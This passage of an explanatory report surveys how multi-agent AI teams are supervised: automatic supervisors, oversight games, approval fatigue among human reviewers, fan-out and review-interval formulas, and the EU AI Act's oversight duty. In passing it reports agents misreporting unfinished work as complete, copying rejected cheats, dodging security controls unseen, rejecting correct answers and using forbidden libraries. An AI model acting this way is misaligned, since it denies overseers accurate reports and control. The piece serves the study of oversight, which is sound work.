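*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SupervisorAgent, which, unlike a classifier of this kind, doesn't need examples of success and failure to learn from. Its trigger uses no AI model and checks for three things: an error message, a repeated action (such as scrolling down a page), and an overlong result from a tool. A language model reviews the overall task, the agent's part in it and the agent's recent actions only when the trigger finds one of these.

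The supervisor can approve the step, add a piece of advice, rewrite what the agent is about to read, or start a helper to check a fact. The option to approve is important when repetition triggers the supervisor, because agents also repeat themselves in many successful runs. A rewrite replaces the original text completely, which is sensible because Vaid's agents copied even cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

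On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, a team answered 50.9% correctly both with and without the supervisor. The supervisor cut average token use by about 30%, from 528,000 to 371,000 per question, including the supervisor's own tokens. Much of the reduction came from shortening long web pages and tool results. Lin and colleagues found that shortening them too much could make the agents perform worse, because the agents had been using apparent clutter, such as page formatting and notices that a text had been cut off.

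A short, fluent, false statement sets off none of the three triggers. In the AI Village, for example, this supervisor would probably have missed o3's remark about a mailing list of 93 people and detected a problem only when the agents kept repeating their searches.

### A supervisor that has to learn when to intervene

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, used a model for the trigger too. At each opportunity, the model answers a single yes-or-no question about whether to intervene. The software doesn't wait for a written answer, but reads the probabilities of the two words and calculates

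v = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

An intervention becomes more likely than not once v exceeds a threshold, which the operator can raise to get fewer interventions. The model reasons at length and writes advice or sends the work back only when an intervention is triggered.

To train the supervisor, the software took moments from earlier runs, tried several interventions at each, and let the agents finish. It compared the results with those of runs it had left alone. From these comparisons, the supervisor learned when an intervention changes the outcome and which interventions improve it.

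The agents answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Their score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. Without a supervisor, a single agent and a team of five both scored about 42.5.

| Setting | Change with an untrained supervisor | Change with a trained supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, about one intervention per question | +1.84 | +6.66 |
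| Team, interventions on about a quarter of turns | −1.04 | +3.90 |
| Team, intervention at every handoff | −7.14 | +5.34 |

The untrained supervisor made the team worse, even though it was a capable general model with instructions, the setup most people would try first. When it intervened at every handoff, the agents took 24.1 turns per question instead of 9.2. Shen and colleagues describe a similar fault inside the team, where a checking agent repeatedly rejected correct answers.

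Even the trained supervisor lowered the team's scores on two of the three sets of simple questions. Its gains came mostly from questions that required several facts. It also ran on a newer, slightly larger model than the agents it supervised, an advantage that a supervisor of the strongest current models wouldn't have. Before relying on any supervisor, a moderator should run the same tasks without one and compare the results.

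### Keeping coding agents from drifting

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used thousands of agents to write a web browser in a week-long run. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Wilson Lin, describes how the company arrived at its design. In an early version, a separate judge decided after each round whether the work was complete or needed another. This helped with coordination, but agents that had gone in a bad direction often couldn't correct themselves until the next round.

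Cursor then tried to keep the agents' contexts fresh while they worked. Agents rewrote their notes instead of adding to them, and condensed their contexts when they filled up. In the agents' instructions, Cursor reminded them of the goal and encouraged them to change direction and challenge assumptions at any time. Cursor removed the judge because the agents seemed reasonably good at finishing their tasks.

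The new lead agent soon began reporting unfinished work as complete. It also stopped launching helpers and did their work itself. Lin thinks it had too many jobs at once, including deciding when the project was done. In the final design, planning agents write no code, and each coding agent works on one task and reports back to the planner that requested it.

Cursor also dropped a central agent that checked and merged all the agents' changes, because hundreds of agents were waiting for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors had also slowed the work, so the company accepted a small, steady number of errors and recommends a repair pass before release. Accepting errors suits code that nobody is using yet but would be a bad rule for emails. Lin reports no measurements comparing the designs, so it is hard to tell how much the fresh notes or any other change helped.

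### A supervisor that forbids giving up

In Station, a simulated research community, the supervisor does nearly the opposite. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, worried that agents would leave hard questions for easier ones. They had reason to, since the research agents that Kirgis and Kapoor's team studied had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments.

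Station runs six agents on models from three companies for 300 time steps, or ticks. In each tick, every agent receives new information and responds once. After a warm-up, each agent must send a research proposal to the supervisor, which is also an agent, and promise to pursue it for at least 60 ticks. The supervisor checks on progress every 10 or 20 ticks but may not suggest research ideas or run experiments. If an agent reports failure and asks to change direction, the supervisor is instructed to "Reject almost all early Pivot Requests" unless continuing the work is truly impossible, for instance because essential software is missing.

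A second mechanism interrupts each agent every 50 ticks and has GPT-5.5 review its work as an outside expert would. In one case, an agent had been studying how a game-playing program represents walls. The review led it to study movable boxes instead, which were much more relevant to the original question about planning.

Du and Chung gave the agents the main questions of three published papers and no web access, then measured the share of each paper's findings that they rediscovered. Station found 62.7% on average. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a lead agent assigns the work, found 15.4%, and The AI Scientist v2 found 14% to 21%, depending on the model.

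Most of this difference can't be due to the supervisor. On the one task where Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the outside reviews, Station's score fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far above Codex's 6.1%. They never removed the supervisor alone, so its share of the 18-point gain is unknown. The average project lasted 67 ticks with both mechanisms and 55.5 without them.

### How preventing one error can cause the other

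Station's rule also keeps agents working on bad ideas, because an idea can be wrong and still be possible to continue. Suppose a team has ten research directions, of which three would succeed by tick 60. At tick 20, all seven bad directions look like failures, and so do two of the good ones. Dropping these nine directions then would save 280 ticks of work on the bad ones, but it would lose two of the three discoveries the team would make by holding every agent to tick 60.

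The better rule depends largely on how many of the directions are bad, and in Station many probably were. Du and Chung asked an author of one of the original papers to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, mostly because they dealt with minor details. The supervisor is instructed to approve most first proposals, and it then holds the agents to them. Having a person spend an hour reading the proposals before the supervisor sees them might therefore help more than any change to the 60-tick rule.

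The outside reviews offer some protection, since one prompt tells the reviewer to check whether the agent keeps changing direction and whether it is stuck on a futile approach. Du and Chung don't report how many ticks agents in Station used on directions they should have dropped.

In a smaller experiment in *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (Fish, 2026), a supervisor running on Claude Opus 4.7 urged a researcher agent running on GPT-5.5 Pro to improve its results on an open mathematical problem. The supervisor had instructions to keep aiming for a better result after each improvement. In one run, the agent raised a bound from about 2.09 to 2.67 in five turns, which took about six hours. Without a supervisor, a single request had reached 2.5 at best. The supervisor then demanded five more turns, which took 13 hours and did not improve the bound further.

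Two other runs got stuck. In one of them, the supervisor added overly specific ideas, although it was weaker at mathematics than the agent it supervised. In both, it seemed to adjust its goals to the slow progress so far. Fish ran each starting prompt only once, so the difference between success and failure could be chance. Still, the 13 hours show that a supervisor that prevents early stopping needs its own stopping rule, such as a pause after two turns without improvement. Here that rule would have avoided the last three turns, which took almost eight hours.

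### Letting the agent decide when to ask

None of these supervisors includes a way to call a person. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an arrangement in which the agent itself decides when to ask for help. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | The person trusts | The person oversees |
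|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | its action goes ahead | its action goes ahead |
| The agent asks | its action goes ahead | the person can keep, replace or stop the action |

In Overman and Bayati's game, the person can't stop an agent that doesn't ask. They chose this rule to represent work in which forced intervention is too expensive or impossible. A moderator with a stop button has more power than the person in the game, but only while watching.

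Their main result gives conditions under which an agent can safely ask less often. Each side's total expected benefit must split into a shared part, Φ, and a separate part that its own choices can't affect:

agent's benefit = Φ + a part that depends only on the person's choices

person's benefit = Φ + a part that depends only on the agent's choices

Suppose the agent stops asking in some situation and benefits. The person's choices haven't changed, so the agent's gain must come from Φ, which the person shares. The person's separate part could still fall, so Overman and Bayati also assume that being asked less never reduces it. Under both conditions, the change can't leave the person worse off.

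The second assumption may fail for a moderator who follows a project through the agents' questions, because fewer questions would leave that person less informed. The first is a strong assumption about the agent's interests. Designers can meet both by giving the agent and the person the same score, with a penalty for an unsafe action and smaller penalties for asking and overseeing. In one simulation, an unsafe action cost 50 points, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. If oversight always prevents the harm, and we ignore later steps, the agent should ask whenever

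50 × the chance of harm > 0.1 + 0.1

which means whenever the chance exceeds 0.4%. But someone has to say in advance which actions are unsafe. That is feasible for deleting files or making payments. It is much harder for research, where the harmful action may be relying on a lemma that nobody knows is false.

Overman and Bayati tested the idea on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. These are strong results, but a second language model stood in for the person, and the designers had labelled which situations were risky. Real people may respond more slowly or stop reading the questions.

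### Why a request must carry information

An agent may also know about a danger that the person can't see. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. A safe retrieval is worth 430 points to the operator and a hazardous one costs 840, so the expected value is

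0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

This is positive, so an operator who relies on these odds lets the robot continue, even if it asks. The robot has seen that the shelf is about to collapse. But asking loses 100 points, and the robot expects the operator to let it continue anyway, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf falls. If both sides understood a request to mean "I have found a hazard", the operator would stop the robot, and they would lose 100 points instead of 840.

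Tong applies the same reasoning to a coding agent that finds a hidden bug its manager can't assess. A bare request for approval is little use here. The agent should state what it found and what could happen, and the manager has to treat this as new evidence. Tong calculated this example rather than testing it, and assumed the agent already knows about the danger. In DeepMind's run, 62 of the 100 agents never noticed the false proofs, so a rule about when to ask would not have helped them.

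### Which failures researchers have measured

To measure false alarms, Barbi and colleagues read 50 cases in which their supervisor had intervened, and found no fault in about a quarter of them. If the supervisor had called a person instead of resetting the game, about three in four calls would have been justified, which many moderators would accept. But the agents often lost this game, and in a team that makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the alarms would probably be false. Because the researchers read only cases in which the supervisor intervened, they couldn't count the errors it missed.

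Missed errors matter most when the supervisor has the same blind spots as the agents, and none of these studies measured how often that happens. A supervisor that looks for uncertainty will overlook an agent that is confidently wrong. Running the supervisor on another company's model may help, but in one of Fish's stuck runs, a Claude supervisor and a GPT researcher both fixated on the same unsuitable type of software. Researchers could measure the problem by planting known errors in a team's work and comparing how many a supervisor catches when it runs on the agents' model with how many it catches on a different one.

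Purposes that nobody wrote down are harder to test for. The closest measurement is the low ratings of Station's proposals, which come from one person and one task. Lin gives examples from Cursor but no counts. The agents there spent time on obscure features because their instructions told them to implement the browser specifications. They neglected speed until the instructions mentioned it and the software enforced time limits. They also used outside code libraries in a browser that was supposed to be built from scratch, until the forbidden ones were listed for a later run. A supervisor with the same instructions would have had no reason to object to any of this.

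## How many agents one person can supervise

Even with an automatic supervisor, a person has to check the work from time to time. Programmers who use coding agents have done this for a while, and the companies that make the agents have recorded how.

### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action by default. Users could switch this off and let the agent run, and they could interrupt it at any moment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how these habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times. (A turn is the work an agent does between a user's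 message and its next stop.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits the numbers, since somebody who approves every action in advance has little reason to interrupt. Other explanations fit too. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more help, and that the default settings steered beginners towards approving. The logs also can't show whether anybody was watching during the 91% of turns that were uninterrupted.

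People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns, however, that it may not be asking at the right moments.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026. Because most turns were so short, these figures are a weak guide to how people behave when they leave a team running overnight. People may get less involved as jobs get bigger. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some part in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and at most 67% on the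 most complex.

### What people miss when they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

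An automatic check, in which a model evaluates each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it would have allowed.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in a practice environment where a disaster would have had no real consequences, and people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence but support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own approval method, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

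In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for its individual and team subscriptions. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions. This seems a much better use of a person's attention, because a request then means something unusual has happened. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

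People review plans much more carefully than single actions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3% of single actions. They may not have rejected the right plans, but they were evidently reading them. A moderator with only a few minutes should probably spend them on the plan.

### Failures that users report

However, an agent may not stick to the plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. It counted a failure only when an agent had handled a job in a way the user didn't expect, and left out tasks that were too hard for the agent. In 11.5% of the failures, the agent had departed from the expected course, often from a plan the user had approved.

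The most common failure, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. One user reported that an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Stopping too early made up 4.5%. Over the 18 months, the share of failures involving endless running, wasted resources or early stopping grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month, while the share involving ignored instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people now hand over bigger jobs, which leave more room for waste. Because the shares must add up to 100%, some of the growth may only reflect the fall in the second share.

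These figures are shares of complaints, and people tend to complain about whatever annoyed them most. Mittal and colleagues therefore also showed short descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it, so the Reddit figures don't measure failure rates. Endless running was common by both measures, and 11 of the 17 users who rated it had experienced it.

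The 73 users also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (the rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites). For example, an agent that gets around a security control usually does so where the user isn't looking. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who only thought it could happen. This may be because experience teaches people what to look for, or because people can only report the failures they noticed.

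### Does supervising agents wear down the skill it needs?

The testers who refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on were probably tired or bored, and a break might have restored their attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that relying on AI also has a more lasting effect, gradually eroding the abilities people need to supervise it. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they need to take over.

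Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study that found a risk of skill loss among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. They also cite research on experienced developers who supervise coding agents. These developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and became distant from the code they had to review.

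Only the last of these studies is about agents, and it describes shortcuts that busy people might take whether or not their skills had declined. To show that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to follow moderators for months and test whether they got worse at finding errors. Anthropic's finding that users interrupt more often as they gain experience is weak evidence against such a loss, though a user can interrupt often and still miss the important errors.

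One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of a long plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Their reply explains well why the job is hard, but it doesn't show that practice won't help. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that people rarely read explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or lead readers to make up their minds too soon.

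They also describe how careless approval could make the agents worse. If developers train models on approvals that people gave without checking the work, the models may learn to produce whatever a tired person will approve, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim.

Several of their remedies seem worthwhile even if the loss of skill proves small. A moderator can write down an opinion before reading the agents' conclusion, do some of the work unaided to stay in practice, and swap with a colleague during long shifts. An organisation can also plant known errors in the agents' work and count how many the moderator catches, much as airports test luggage screeners with artificial images of threats. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse this monitoring to judge staff performance.

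### The fan-out formula

More agents produce more to read, but a person's reading speed stays the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

Robotics researchers have tried to calculate how many robots one person can supervise at once, a number they call the fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich derived it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to correct it.

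fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. While it works, the moderator can spend five minutes on each of six other agents, then return to the first just as it needs attention again. One moderator can therefore supervise seven agents.

With seven agents, the moderator is busy every minute of the day. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Paul Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people's performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. (The argument about lost skills is Margaret Mitchell's.) Seventy per cent of seven is 4.9, so the moderator should take on four agents.

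Agents also don't need help at convenient intervals. If two need it at once, one has to wait. An agent may wait much longer if the moderator doesn't realise that it needs help at all. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If an agent waits five minutes on average, the fan-out falls from seven to four, and if it waits ten minutes, to three.

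Cummings and Mitchell measured this waiting by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed they needed help. Dealing with a problem took 82 seconds. Including these delays lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software the operators used. The reduction was 36% with the most automated version, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

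The operators struggled most with a version that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but a dashboard that prompts a moderator to keep rearranging the task list could easily have the same effect.

Switching between agents takes time too. Olsen and Goodrich think the effort of working out what a robot has been doing is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. A moderator likewise has to read what an agent has done before deciding anything, which takes longer when the agents are working on different projects.

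The moderator also has to know the neglect time. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. If the moderator in the example trusts the agents to work alone for only ten minutes, he or she will have time for only three. If the moderator trusts them for an hour and takes on 13, each agent will be off course for nearly half the time. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both predicted that people could manage more robots than they did.

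Turn lengths in Claude Code give a rough range for coding agents. If an agent stops every 45 seconds and needs a 45-second reply, one person can keep two going. If it runs for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the formula gives ten. Both figures are optimistic, because an agent can go wrong long before it stops. Olsen and Goodrich noticed the same problem with robots, which can look very effective as they speed towards a target even when they are heading into a dead end.

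### How often to look

If agents can go wrong without visible signs, the moderator needs to check them on a schedule. The example calculation below uses invented numbers.

Suppose a review costs C dollars and an agent makes serious errors at a rate of r per hour. All its work after an error is worthless, which wastes w dollars an hour until the next review finds the error. If the moderator reviews the work every t hours, the reviews cost C/t per hour. An error is equally likely at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts t/2 hours and wastes wt/2 dollars. With r errors an hour, the total hourly cost is

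C/t + rwt/2

Looking more often raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

t = √(2C/(rw))

If a review costs $50, the agent makes one serious error every 40 hours and its work costs $10 an hour, then t = √(100/0.25) = 20 hours. Reviews and wasted work each cost $2.50 an hour, or $5 in total. (The $10 is on the high side. Carlini's 16 agents cost about $4 an hour each, if they ran throughout the two weeks of the compiler project.)

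The moderator can use the formula with rough figures. Reviewing every 10 hours instead of every 20 raises the hourly cost from $5 to $6.25, and an error rate four times as high only halves the best interval. The moderator can estimate the error rate from past reviews. For example, ten serious errors in 400 hours of agents' work is one every 40 hours.

With 16 agents, the interval between reviews depends on whether an error spoils one agent's work or the whole team's, and on whether one $50 review can cover all 16 agents.

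| Team | Cost of a review | Wasted per hour after an error | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | $50 | $10 | 20 hours |
| 16 separate agents, one review for all | $50 | $10 | 5 hours |
| 16 agents, any error spoils all the work, one review for all | $50 | $160 | 1.25 hours |
| 16 separate agents, each reviewed in full | $800 | $10 | 20 hours |
| 16 agents, any error spoils all the work, each reviewed in full | $800 | $160 | 5 hours |

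Sixteen agents make 16 times as many errors as one, so a single review that covers all of them is worth doing four times as often. If the agents also build on one another's results, each error wastes 16 times as much work, and the best interval between reviews shrinks by another factor of four. Keeping agents' work separate until somebody has checked it therefore saves the moderator a lot of time.

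The moderator's working day also limits the number of agents. If $50 pays for half an hour of an expert's time, one person can do 16 reviews in eight hours. An agent that runs around the clock and is reviewed every 20 hours needs 1.2 reviews a day, so one person can look after 13 separate agents, or nine if reviews take up no more than 70% of the day. If any error spoils the whole team's work and each agent still needs a full review, one person can look after only five agents, even when doing nothing but reviews. The 16 agents in the last row would need eight hours of reading every five hours, which is impossible for one person.

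The calculation so far assumes that a review catches every error. If it catches only half, an error survives one extra interval on average, so it lasts 1.5t hours instead of t/2. The best interval for one agent then falls to √(C/(1.5rw)), or about 11.5 hours. A moderator can estimate the catch rate by having a colleague plant errors. The formula also assumes that every review has the same chance of finding an error, even one that earlier reviews missed. But a moderator who missed a flaw yesterday because the method was unfamiliar will probably miss it again today, so a different reviewer would help more than another review by the same person.

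The formula's main assumption is that errors are rare enough that a second seldom occurs before somebody finds the first. In the one-agent example, the agent makes half an error every 20 hours on average, which isn't especially rare. An exact calculation, in which an agent can't spoil work that is already worthless, gives an interval of about 24 hours. But reviewing every 20 hours costs only seven cents an hour more than reviewing every 24, so the simpler formula is good enough here.

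It also assumes that errors come at a steady rate and that waste builds up evenly, which isn't true of errors that spread quickly. DeepMind's outbreak of false proofs lasted 27 minutes, so reviews every 75 minutes would have had a 64% chance of missing it while it was happening. Software has to watch for outbreaks like that between reviews, and it can check far more often than a person because each check costs much less. If an automatic check cost 50 cents and found errors as reliably as a person, the best interval for one agent would be two hours.

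Finally, the formula counts only the agents' running costs as a loss, so emails, payments and other irreversible actions still need approval in advance.

### What the EU AI Act expects of a person

In the European Union, some of this supervision will be a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and intervene, override or reverse what it does. The article also mentions a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so most of today's research and programming agent teams would probably fall outside the rule.

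These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for systems built into products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which the National Law Review reported had entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, listed human oversight among the duties that the proposal would delay. *Everything You Need to Know About the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from the software company viso.ai, says the oversight duty is no lighter than before.

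People can meet part of this requirement. They can stop a system quickly once they know something is wrong and control the machines, as the UK's AI Security Institute did within an hour in July 2026. But they are much less reliable at noticing problems. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though the text was in front of them, and the drone operators took far longer to notice problems than to deal with them.

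The evidence doesn't show that trained overseers would fail, because Anthropic's testers had no special responsibility for safety and the drone study was tiny. The Act requires organisations to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but Article 14 sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee and no minimum share of errors that the person must catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules rarely account for what an overseer can realistically do.

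Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from lighter rules, but its own test supports this argument. It would be more useful to require organisations to show that their overseers notice problems. An organisation preparing for December 2027 could plant errors at the start and end of a shift and compare how many its overseers catch. If the number fell as sharply as it did among Anthropic's testers, shorter shifts would probably help more than a better stop button.
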